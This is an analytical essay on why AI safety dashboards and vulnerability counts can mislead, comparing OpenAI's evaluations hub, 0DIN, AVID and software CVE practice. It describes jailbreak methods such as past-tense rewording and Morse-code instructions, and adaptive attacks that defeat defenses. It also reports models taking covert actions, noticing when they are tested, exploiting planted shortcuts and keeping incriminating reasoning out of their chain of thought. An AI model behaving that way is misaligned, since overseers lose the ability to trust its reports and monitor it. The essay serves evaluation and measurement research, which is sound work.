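# When dashboards of known vulnerabilities give false assurance about AI safety

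## What an AI safety dashboard counts

An AI safety dashboard is a web page or report that summarizes the safety of an AI model in a few numbers. Developers publish dashboards about their own models, and security firms publish them about other companies' models. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The unsafe behavior that dashboards cover ranges from helping with a crime to inventing facts or deleting a user's files without permission.

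Most of the numbers on an AI safety dashboard are counts of known failures, pass rates or severity tallies. A count of known failures is the number of distinct undesired behaviors that someone has found and recorded, usually in a maintained catalogue. A pass rate is the share of test items on which the model behaved acceptably. Security firms often publish an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempted attacks that a grader judged to have produced the undesired behavior. A severity tally sorts failures by how bad they would be, and some publishers reduce the tally to a single score. Highflame, a company that scans models for security problems, publishes a formula that adds 100 points for each critical finding, 50 for a high one, 10 for a medium one, 2 for a low one and 1 for an informational one. Fifty low findings therefore add as much to the score as one critical finding,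 and a score of 0 means that the scan found no issues.

### OpenAI's safety evaluations hub

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), launched on May 14, 2025, consists mostly of pass rates. OpenAI already published such results in system cards, which accompany model releases, but those described a model only as it stood at launch. Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* that the company meant to update the hub with "major model updates".

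The hub has four categories of test. Disallowed-content tests send the model requests it should decline, such as those for hateful material or illicit advice. Jailbreak tests use prompts that people or programs have written to get around the model's safety training. Hallucination tests measure how often the model answers factual questions incorrectly. Instruction-hierarchy tests give the model conflicting instructions and check that it follows the higher-ranking source. System messages rank above developer messages, which rank above user messages.

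Scores at launch varied widely between tests, according to eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More Secure’* (2025). Most models scored about 0.99 out of 1 for declining harmful requests. On StrongReject, an academic set of common jailbreaks, scores ran from 0.23 to 0.85. On jailbreaks from human red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's failures by making it misbehave), they ran from 0.90 to 1.00.

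eWEEK took this to mean that the models were robust against manual attacks and weak against automated ones. The scoring makes that reading doubtful. For StrongReject, OpenAI reports a measure called goodness@0.1, the model's safety against the top 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. Suppose a tester tries 20 techniques on one prompt, and the model withstands 18 of them completely and gives way completely to the other 2. Its average score is 0.90, but its goodness@0.1 is 0, because those two techniques are the top tenth. OpenAI describes no such filter for the human-written prompts, so some of the gap may come from the arithmetic.

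The 0.99 should be read alongside a second figure, because a model that refused every request would score 1 for declining harmful ones. OpenAI therefore also measures how often a model complies with harmless requests. On that measure, o3-mini scored highest at 0.80, and the other models scored between 0.65 and 0.79.

OpenAI says the hub holds only "a subset" of its safety tests and gives "a snapshot". It also says that as models improve, older tests stop showing meaningful differences between them, a problem it calls saturation. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* raised another limit at the launch, which is that OpenAI runs the tests and chooses which results to publish.

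In October 2025 OpenAI still listed the hub among its transparency channels. By May 2026 the company's main safety page directed readers to a newer "deployment safety hub", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to web pages. In November 2026 the home page of the newer site, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, listed system cards and addenda but did not include the old hub's scores across models.

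The cards hold far more detail than the hub did, but they are harder to compare. For its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI used a harder set of disallowed-content tests because the standard ones had become "relatively saturated". It built the new set around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The new model's pass rates ranged from 0.70 to 0.96. Because the tests had changed, the gap between these rates and the 0.99 of a year earlier does not show that OpenAI's models had become much less safe. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones.

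Even within one card, results depend heavily on the choice of test. The Astra card covers prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the model. On OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. On 1,810 attacks selected by the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, even with safeguards on. The first figure is an average over single queries, while the second accounts for an attacker who keeps trying, and the two tests used different attacks.

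### The 0DIN scorecard

0DIN is Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI models, which pays outside researchers for flaws they find. Its public scorecard has a page for each model. *GPT-o1* covers OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The top of the page shows a score of 0.1 and the words "Low Risk", followed by "1.1% risk" and "6 vulnerabilities". The page then lists six evaluations from June and July 2025 and notes that evaluations are "randomly sampled". Their ratings range from 1.5 to 3.5 on a ten-point scale, with a mean of about 2.5.

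These numbers do not fit together in any obvious way. If the six evaluations were the whole test, six vulnerabilities would make a failure rate of 100%. Six failures would be 1.1% of roughly 545 attempts, but the page gives no such total and no formula for the 0.1 or the 1.1%. 0DIN's *Research*, an outline of the program's methods, gives no formula for them either. It describes a severity score from 0 to 10 for each jailbreak, which depends partly on how many different models the jailbreak works on. The "Low Risk" label may be fair to o1, but readers cannot check it from the page.

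0DIN has since adopted a clearer measure. Its *LLM Security Rankings* lists each model's attack success rate and the counts behind it. For example, 492 of 1,385 probes (automated replays of jailbreaks that 0DIN has confirmed) succeeded against GPT-5.4, a rate of 36%, which 0DIN labels "High".

0DIN's headline average can drop steeply because the list of models has changed, without any model having become safer. It fell from 18.0% across 22 models in July 2026 to 7.2% across 26 in September. Of July's top five models, GPT-5.4 had the same result in September. The other four, with rates from 34% to 62%, were all missing from September's top five, where 18% was enough for third place.

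A dashboard's labels can also mislead readers. 0DIN's page for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reports 21,428 "probes passed" out of 390,849. That is about 5.5%, which matches the page's average attack success rate, so a "pass" appears to mean that the attack succeeded. The page also gives an "ASR score" of 8.5% without explaining how it differs from the average rate.

### Software vulnerabilities and model failures

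The word "vulnerability" comes from software security, where it has a narrower meaning. The standard catalogue in that field is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. A CVE is a public identifier for one known flaw in a software product, usually in particular versions. Everyone who runs an affected version has the flaw until they install a patched version.

Most model failures happen only some of the time. The same prompt may produce a harmful answer three times in a hundred, and a small change in wording may double that rate or bring it close to zero. Developers respond with further training, which changes many behaviors at once, sometimes for the worse. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the pass rate OpenAI measured for nonviolent illicit requests rose from 0.927 to 0.957, while the rate for gory content fell from 0.867 to 0.703. Only the fall was statistically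 significant.

In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, the chipmaker NVIDIA concludes from this difference that models should almost never receive CVEs. It starts from CVE policy, which defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For any proposed entry, NVIDIA then asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. It answers no to both for jailbreaks and leaks of training data, arguing that the model is turning inputs into outputs as it was trained to, and that every model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack.

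NVIDIA compares the situation to a database that exposes secrets because an application lets strangers send it raw queries. Both the flaw and the fix are in the application. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that someone has poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger sets off bad behavior. Such a model is a specific file that users can identify and remove.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in its rule, because the models it publishes would rarely acquire a public record of flaws, although its software frameworks still would. Its argument is also stronger on which flaws should get identifiers than on who is responsible for fixing them. The maker of an application can filter a model's output but often cannot retrain the model, so a failure that gets no CVE may end up with no one responsible for it. 0DIN takes the opposite approach and pays its model bounties only for flaws in the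 model itself, not in the surrounding software. It also has a commercial interest, since it advertises a scanner built from the attacks researchers submit.

The six "vulnerabilities" on the o1 page are attacks that worked to some degree, rather than six separate flaws that OpenAI could fix one at a time. Whoever keeps the catalogue decides whether to count a family of similar attacks as one entry or five.

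### From failure to number

Cases drop out at each step before a failure can affect a number on a dashboard. The failure has to occur, someone has to notice and report it, and the dashboard's keeper has to accept it, rate it and decide whether it still counts.

Testing may miss a failure because it is too rare to occur during the tests or because nobody is testing for it. Wiggers recounts that shortly before the hub opened, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users noticed that it had become overly agreeable. None of the hub's four categories measures agreeableness. OpenAI's published benchmarks also had no test set for emotional reliance on a chatbot until OpenAI created one for an October 2025 addendum to a system card.

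Problems can also become harder to notice as models change. OpenAI simulated Astra's behavior on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and counted about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags were based on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Most of the drop may well reflect better behavior, since Astra also did better on tests that look at actions, but this count alone can't show how much of the drop occurred because bad behavior became harder to see.

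Dashboards also miss vulnerabilities that people find but never report. A user who wanted a harmful answer has no reason to report getting one. 0DIN doesn't accept reports from people who work for Mozilla or the model's maker, or from people in countries under US sanctions, and it asks for government identification before it pays.

To be accepted, a report to 0DIN must be original and affect the latest generation of models, so a flaw that survives only in an older model still in wide use does not qualify. 0DIN rejects 83% of submissions, but many of those are presumably duplicates or claims that did not hold up, so the figure does not measure how many real failures go uncounted. Some exclusions depend on the model. Under 0DIN's *Program Scope*, jailbreaks that yield information on illicit substances are ineligible for Anthropic's Claude models, while Google's Gemini models have no such exclusion,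 so their counts of accepted reports are not directly comparable. According to *0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark* (Figueroa, 2025), 0DIN ran each submission against every model in scope and paid only if it scored 70% or more on at least one model, so an attack that scored 60% on all of them earned nothing.

Each accepted failure receives a rating, and a dashboard omits failures rated below its cutoff, whether or not the rating matches the harm. OpenAI's 53%, for example, leaves out everything below severity 3. Finally, someone decides that the failure is fixed. 0DIN publishes the details of a model flaw only once it judges, at its sole discretion, that the flaw "no longer materially impacts mainstream models". This keeps attacks that still work away from people who would misuse them, but it also means that the published write-ups omit those flaws.

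### False assurance and four views of the numbers

False assurance is confidence in a model's safety that exceeds what the evidence supports. A dashboard can create it even when every figure is accurate. OpenAI planted forbidden shortcuts in a set of very hard hacking exercises and found that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. Six days after publishing the card that reports these results, the company expanded its discussion of limitations, and the card now warns that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. A reader who overlooks that warning may trust Astra more than the test justifies.

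How often people think dashboards give false assurance, and what they would do about it, depends on what they think the numbers are worth. There are four main views. One is that counting known failures is useful because a failure has to be written down before developers can fix it or others can learn from it. Skeptics hold that a count mostly reflects how hard people looked. A more statistical view is that a clean result, meaning a test run with no observed failures, is evidence whose strength can be calculated. Others look first at the people who produce the numbers and argue that their incentives distort what gets reported.

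## The case for counting known failures

People who build catalogues of AI failures defend them mainly as a way to prevent repeats. The AI Incident Database's *About* page compares the project to accident records in transport and describes its purpose as helping developers "mitigate or avoid repeated bad outcomes". A catalogue can serve that purpose even if its total is a poor measure of how safe any one model is.

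### Finding out that an old failure has returned

Regression testing means rerunning old tests on a new version of a system to see whether anything that used to work has broken. It is very important for language models because training that fixes one behavior can damage another. Without a list of known failures, red teamers might find an old failure again, but they could not tell that it was old or which version was the last without it.

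Suppose a developer keeps a catalogue of 200 prompts that once produced harmful answers. Version 1 of its model handles 180 of them acceptably and version 2 handles 188, so the pass rate rises from 90% to 94%. A prompt-by-prompt comparison shows that version 2 handles 15 of the 20 prompts that version 1 failed, but fails 7 that version 1 handled. If all 7 concern self-harm, the developer may well delay the release despite the higher pass rate.

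The developer also has to run each prompt many times. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 3% of the time will pass a single run 97% of the time, so some of the 15 apparent fixes and some of the 7 apparent regressions could be due to chance. Running that prompt 100 times gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

We can see that GPT-5.5 Instant's pass rate for gory content dropped only because OpenAI ran the same test on the previous model.

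### Checking one model's failures in others

Many jailbreaks work on several models, so a failure in one is a good reason to test the rest. Three public catalogues help with this, although they record different things.

The AI Incident Database collects harmful events involving AI systems, mostly from news reports. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, bringing its numbering to 1618. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that recorded incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the 2024 total. These figures depend heavily on how incidents are collected. An OECD monitor that uses a news feed listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, roughly 12 times as many as the AI Incident Database. Atherton, the database's lead editor, also warns against treating clusters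 of entries as incident rates. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo because he went back through local coverage there.

The entries can still help someone about to deploy a system. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes how Trustible, a company that sponsors the database, links past incidents to its customers' plans. Software writes a short statement of purpose for the system in each incident and for each planned use, then looks for statements with similar meanings. A company planning to give its programmers a code-completion tool would see an incident in which a different tool produced unlicensed code, which a search by product name would miss. The method can only find incidents that are in the database, and Kornilova and colleagues caution that finding no match is not evidence that a use is safe.

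AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, records failures in particular models and software. It distinguishes itself from the incident database by including the details others need to reproduce a failure. AVID recently reorganized around general-purpose AI and added 277 reports in one release, according to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*. The numbering for 2026 has since reached 709 in AVID's *Database*.

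Hundreds of those reports come from running one open-source scanner, Garak, on one model after another. For example, a probe that hides instructions in Morse code has separate reports for Kimi K2, Mistral Small, gpt-oss-20b and rnj-1. Someone discovered the trick once and anyone can now try it on a new model, which is the shared-learning argument in practice. But the total is hard to interpret, because each Garak report covers one probe on one model, while a single jailbreak report from another source may cover several models. The Garak titles also give the probe and the model but no result, so a count of titles is partly a count of tests rather than failures.

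AVID used to group its reports into "vulnerabilities", or recurring failure modes. It has paused adding new vulnerabilities because, as Majumdar explains, the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack methods run by the US nonprofit MITRE, is organized into tactics, which are an attacker's aims, and techniques for achieving them. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training body, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* lists about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques. Companies use ATLAS to plan defenses and rehearse attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, with contributing to the latest phase of work. That phase also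 produced scripts that organizations can use to practice prompt injection against their own chatbots.

### Getting reports to the people who need them

Public catalogues do not guarantee that a developer hears about a flaw found in a rival's model. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a remedy based on software security, with standard report forms, legal protection for good-faith testers and a center to distribute reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a center could work. Each report would carry tags, so Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

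Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have now built a version of this, which they describe in *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organizations, but they found "little evidence" that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. FLARE-AI has six required fields, and a reporter can send the completed report to several developers and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether this increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

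Many companies are not ready to receive such reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies, and those policies usually left out the failures that safety dashboards cover. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time and hallucinations 17%. Shared learning is therefore more a reason to build these systems than a benefit they already provide.

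### Whether a few patterns cover most failures

A catalogue of known failures would be more useful if failures repeated, because a short list could then cover most of what goes wrong. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) postulates that if a team has seen T failures of a model in one fixed use, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction, those failures fall into at most A + σ ln T distinct kinds, where A and σ are constants for that use. The number of kinds stops growing once the team has seen every kind that can occur in that use.

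The logarithm makes the list grow very slowly. With A at 0 and σ at 1.85, the values Arbuzov and colleagues use for planning, 10,000 failures would contain at most 17 kinds and 300,000 failures at most 23. If the true number of kinds stays close to the limit, finding five more takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many.

The evidence comes from existing studies that sorted errors into categories. ErrorAtlas sorted the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into only 17 categories. On the coding test HumanEval, two error types accounted for 86% of failures across 14 models. The HumanEval figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the larger category, AssertionError, means only that the program ran and gave a wrong answer, which dozens of different misunderstandings could produce. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured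 how well such labels match the underlying causes.

The paper also acknowledges that the central test is missing. The value of 1.85 is roughly 17 divided by the natural logarithm of 10,000, so it comes from a single point and cannot show the shape of the curve. A power law is a serious alternative, since the number of different words in a text grows that way. If the number of kinds grew with the square root of the number of failures, a list of 17 kinds at 10,000 failures would reach about 93 at 300,000, compared with 23 under logarithmic growth. Telling the two apart would require drawing larger and larger samples of failures from one fixed use and counting the distinct kinds in each. No one had published such a discovery curve for any catalogue of language-model errors when the paper appeared.

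Even if the postulate holds, it applies only within a fixed use. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that no finite list of fixes can cover every kind of failure in open-ended use, where new tasks and tools keep creating new ones. Their evidence is also much more about wrong answers than unsafe ones. Covering the common failures helps ordinary users a lot, but an attacker can search for a rare failure and use it repeatedly. The case for counting known failures is therefore fairly good for a hospital's document-search assistant and much weaker for a general chatbot that strangers are trying to break.

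### Numbers that outsiders can check

Outsiders can dispute a published number if the publisher also releases the data behind it. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, for example, gives item-by-item results for 400 harmful requests that Stanford's HELM Safety project put to 81 models, a total of 32,400 responses. A reader who doubts a model's score can find the requests it failed and judge whether the automated grader was right, which 0DIN's page for o1 did not allow.

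Checking the details also prevents false comparisons. The original HarmBench evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different grader, while HELM Safety sends the requests unmodified. Two companies could therefore both quote a HarmBench score but have measured different things. Stanford AIMS also marks the test as saturated, which warns readers not to make much of a high score.

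### When developers train on the catalogue

The main objection to counting known failures is that developers often fix a recorded failure by training the model on it. The model then passes that test, but it may have learned only to recognize those prompts, so the pass is weak evidence of how it would respond to similar prompts it has not seen.

Rewording alone can be enough to undo a model's refusals. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) asked GPT-4o how people used to do harmful things instead of how to do them. Direct requests succeeded 1% of the time, but trying 20 past-tense rewordings of each request succeeded for 88% of them. Some of the increase comes from having 20 tries, but a model that had learned what it should not help with would not have complied so often. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples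 of refusing past-tense requests, which largely fixed the weakness. The AVID catalogue has since listed results from a past-tense probe for Mistral Small and gpt-oss-20b, so developers can now train against that wording too.

Evidence from 2025 experiments is mixed. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Some of these defenses were filters or special prompts rather than training, but the results still show that a defense can stop a fixed list of attacks and fail against new ones.

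Schoen and colleagues had better results in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason through written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model often recognized that it was being tested, which itself lowered the rate, so the improvement in real use may be smaller. Still, memorized prompts can't easily explain such a large fall on unfamiliar tasks. Training on general principles may carry over better than training on a list of cases, but these studies differ in too many ways to settle that.

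OpenAI's move to harder disallowed-content tests in 2026 is weaker evidence for the objection. The lower scores on the new tests show that the old tests missed many failures despite a near-perfect score, but they don't show that training on the old tests was the reason.

Some fixes don't depend on training. Arbuzov and colleagues point to software that blocks any output that would break a required format, which eliminates that kind of failure for new prompts as well as old ones. No comparable rule exists for harmful advice, because a program cannot recognize it as reliably as it can detect a missing bracket.

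Defenders of catalogues reply that developers can keep some cases out of training. For each failure, a developer could write 30 variants, train on 20 and test on the other 10. If the model passes the 20 and fails the 10, the fix was superficial. This restores much of the test's value, but the result depends on how different the variants are. Ten paraphrases in the present tense would not have exposed the past-tense problem. It is better to have someone who has not seen the training examples write the held-out cases, and to include some that use a different trick to reach the same harm. The developer also needs to replace these cases from time to time, because repeatedly choosing the model version that scores best on them gradually fits the model to them too.

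A case used in training is still useful for regression testing. If a later version fails a prompt that an earlier version was trained on, the developer has learned something important.

### What a catalogue can support

A catalogue supports claims about the cases in it. The developer in the earlier example could truthfully publish this: "Version 2 handled 188 of our 200 recorded cases. It fixed 15 that version 1 failed and failed 7 that version 1 handled." The statement would be better if it also included the number of runs per case and separate results for cases the developer kept out of training.

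One well-documented failure can refute a claim that a model never does something, and a reproducible entry lets other developers test their own models for the same failure. Neither use requires a complete catalogue, but a claim that a model has few failures requires a nearly complete one, or at least a good estimate of how many failures are missing.

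## Why security researchers distrust vulnerability counts

Software security has had public catalogues of flaws for much longer than AI has, and many people who run or study them think the totals are a poor guide to a product's security. In *Why Counting Flaws is Flawed*, Krebs (2010) complained that once or twice a year a security company would count the flaws found and fixed in popular programs and name the ten worst, and the security press would repeat the result as news. Flater, in slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, called the count of known vulnerabilities "unsuitable as a surrogate measure of vulnerability".

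### The number fixed and the number present

Meneely and Keller (2025) argue mainly, in *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, an opinion piece for the computer science magazine Communications of the ACM, that the number of vulnerabilities people have fixed in a product is different from the number it contains. They give the example of someone saying that Microsoft fixed 30 vulnerabilities while macOS had only 12. Microsoft's software may have contained more flaws, or Microsoft may have searched harder. Nobody can tell which from the two figures, because nobody knows how many flaws either product had to begin with.

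Finding a vulnerability is both bad news and good news. Meneely and Keller compare it to catching a mouse in a trap, which shows that the house had at least one mouse and that the trap works. An empty trap could mean that there are no mice or that the bait was wrong.

They also ask readers to choose between two airplanes after a short meeting with each one's mechanic. The first mechanic wears a suit, describes a 1,000-point checklist and reports no problems. The second wears a stained T-shirt and has ten years of records showing what she repaired, how she found each fault and what her team changed afterwards. Most people would probably fly on the second plane, but the story is a little unfair to the first, which might be newer and better built. The second mechanic is reassuring because she explains how she searches and learns, and a bare list of several hundred repairs would be much less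 comforting. The story is good evidence that a clean record means little when we don't know how anyone searched, but not that a long list of faults is a good sign.

Meneely and Keller want security metrics to use the number of reported vulnerabilities as their denominator. A product with no reports would then have an undefined score, because calculating it would require dividing by zero, and readers would have to ask whether anyone had looked for vulnerabilities. This rule is sensible for products that nobody has searched, but it discards information when a skilled team attacks a product for a year and finds nothing, because that team has learned something about the product's security.

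### How search effort changes a count

The expected number of findings is roughly the number of flaws present multiplied by the chance of finding each one. Suppose each hour of searching has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw. The chance of having found that flaw after t hours is then 1 − 0.99^t, which is about 10% after 10 hours and 87% after 200.

| | Flaws present | Hours of search | Chance of finding each flaw | Expected findings |
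|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 200 | 87% | 17 |
| System B | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 |

System A has a fifth as many flaws as System B but nearly twice as many findings. If the owners fix everything they find and add no new flaws, A will have about 3 flaws left and B about 90. Searching each system for 10 hours would have made the comparison fair, with expected findings of 2 for A and 10 for B.

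Vulnerability counts may not be comparable even when the searches took equal hours, because searchers differ in skill and tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox is very unlikely to have become ten times less secure in two versions, so most of the increase must have come from a better search.

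Attacks on AI models show the same effect. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of the defenses they tested by using better attacks than the original evaluations had, even though the defenses had not changed.

People who test models have an advantage over people who count software flaws because they often know how many attempts they made. 0DIN's attack success rates, for example, do not rise merely because it runs more probes, although they do not correct for how good the probes are. Flater argues that it is usually nonsense to call one program five times as vulnerable as another, because vulnerability is a quality with no unit. That objection is weaker for language models, since one model can be five times as likely as another to give a harmful answer to a fixed set of prompts, though the comparison holds only for those prompts.

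### How bias enters a vulnerability database

*Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013), a paper for the Black Hat security conference, describes four kinds of bias that affect a vulnerability count before any analyst sees it. Steve Christey and Brian Martin wrote from experience running large vulnerability databases, Christey as editor of the CVE list at MITRE and Martin through his work on the Open Sourced Vulnerability Database.

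Selection bias arises because researchers choose which software to examine and which types of flaw to look for, and because database maintainers cannot monitor every place where people announce flaws. Publication bias arises because researchers and maintainers release only some of what they know. Christey and Martin coined the term "abstraction bias" for differences in how databases divide flaws into entries. For example, one database may list ten flaws under a single identifier, while another may give each flaw its own. Measurement bias covers mistakes in checking and rating a flaw, such as recording something that was never a vulnerability.

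One or two researchers can change the statistics for a whole class of flaws or for a single product. In August 2008 one researcher using simple methods caused a large spike in reports of symlink flaws, in which an attacker uses a file shortcut to make a program open the wrong file. Starting in 2012, a pair of researchers caused a similar spike for a single product. Christey and Martin also describe a prominent researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, then began keeping new ones private to give his business an advantage. If the public count fell after that, the systems were not necessarily safer.

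AI catalogues have the same problem, as the AI Incident Database's Kosovo entries and AVID's hundreds of Garak reports show.

Christey and Martin think good vulnerability statistics are possible but very difficult to produce and to qualify properly. Martin, blogging as Jericho (2013), wrote that their talk included some "good-ish" examples because the two had not yet seen truly good ones.

### Claims that no observation can refute

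*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives a logical argument for part of this distrust. Although a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, no observation can show that it is secure, because a later attack may succeed. A system with no known vulnerabilities may therefore still have some that nobody has found.

Herley uses this asymmetry to show that nobody can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. A critic would have to find a system that lacks the measure and will still avoid bad outcomes, but nobody can observe this because it depends on the system's whole future. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, since someone could guess it next year. Because no evidence can justify removing a measure, security advice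 tends to accumulate as new attacks justify adding more.

A claim that a measure improves security can be hard to refute if its supporters can explain away a lack of results. The measure may help only in an emergency, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route, or the attack may be so rare that detecting a difference would take millions of users and several years. As a partial remedy, Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make an observable difference. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim is false.

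The "Low Risk" label on 0DIN's page for o1 comes with no test conditions, so it is hard to say what would show it to be wrong. A developer could instead claim that at most 10 of 1,000 specified attacks will succeed when an outside laboratory runs them next month, which an eleventh success would refute.

The argument applies equally to a critic who insists that every model with a clean record must have a serious flaw, because no amount of testing could prove that critic wrong. It also concerns proof rather than probability, so a thousand failed attacks can make it very unlikely that attacks of that kind often succeed, even though they do not prove that the model is secure.

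### Type recidivism

Meneely and Keller do not want people to stop counting vulnerabilities altogether. They would count how often a project repeats its mistakes, using a measure they call type recidivism:

type recidivism = reports of a type already seen in the project ÷ all reports in the project

They suggest taking the types from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public classification of software weaknesses. They consider a low result good because it suggests that the team's search finds many types of flaw, and that the team responds to a flaw by improving the design as well as patching the one mistake. They propose similar measures for flaws in previously flawed parts of the program, and for flaws by programmers whose earlier code had flaws.

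For example, Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. On November 2, 2026, it listed 12 findings with published CVEs in wolfSSL, a cryptography library. Four allowed writes outside the proper area of memory and one allowed reads outside it. Three failed to check that data was authentic, two validated certificates incorrectly and two involved weak cryptography. The 12 findings fall into five types, so five were the first of their type and seven were repeats. If wolfSSL had no other reports, its type recidivism would be 7/12, or 58%.

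This result depends heavily on how we define a type. If we merge the two memory types into one and the three security-check types into another, 10 of the 12 findings are repeats and recidivism is 83%. If we define types so narrowly that no two findings match, recidivism is 0%. The number of reports is also debatable, because one of the 12 findings has two CVEs. Counting CVEs instead of findings gives 8/13, or 62%. This is a small example of Christey and Martin's abstraction bias.

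A more serious weakness is that recidivism rises as people search more. When n reports cover k types, recidivism is 1 − k/n. If a project's flaws come in 12 types and all 12 have appeared by its 20th report, it would score 40% at that point and 94% by its 200th report, even if the team had worked equally well throughout. If AI failures come in as few kinds as Arbuzov and colleagues postulate, 17 among 10,000 failures, recidivism would be 99.8%. A project with only one report would score 0%, the best possible result. Recidivism therefore has much of the problem that Meneely and Keller wanted to avoid, unless readers compare projects at the same number of reports, such as the first 50 for each.

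The score can also mislead. Someone who looks for only one type of flaw, like the symlink researcher of 2008, would raise a project's recidivism even if the team had changed nothing. A program with twenty reported flaws of twenty different types would score 0%, though it might contain every sort of mistake. Meneely and Keller offer no data on whether projects with low recidivism suffer fewer attacks.

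Comparing language models this way would be even harder, because the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. A developer that keeps its own categories fixed could still learn something from the measure. If it trains a model to refuse requests disguised as fiction and half of the next month's reports are of that type, the training probably didn't work very well.

### What the Glasswing ledger counts

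There has since been a dispute over counts on Anthropic's dashboard. The dashboard is part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026 to give companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview for finding flaws in important software. It includes a running ledger of individual findings. The dashboard and ledger cover flaws that AI found in other people's software, not flaws in Claude or any other AI model, so they are not evidence of how safely Claude behaves.

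The dispute is useful here because almost every number on the dashboard has a different denominator. These were the main figures on November 2:

| Figure | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any checking |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms had checked, about 17% of the total |
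| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real, or 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Reports sent to the people who look after the software, in 680 projects |
| Patched upstream | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers had released a fix |
| Ledger entries | 7,349 | Findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report, including duplicates and withdrawn ones |
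| Marked fixed | 217 | Ledger entries with the status "fixed" |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 94.2% true-positive rate as the share of firm-reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It does not measure how many findings were new or worth fixing. It also excludes the 31,590 candidates that the firms had not reviewed. Claude would have found about 35,800 real flaws if 94.2% of those were also real, but only about 12,300 if 20% were. The reviewed findings are not a random sample and may be quite different from the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to those that look critical or high in severity.

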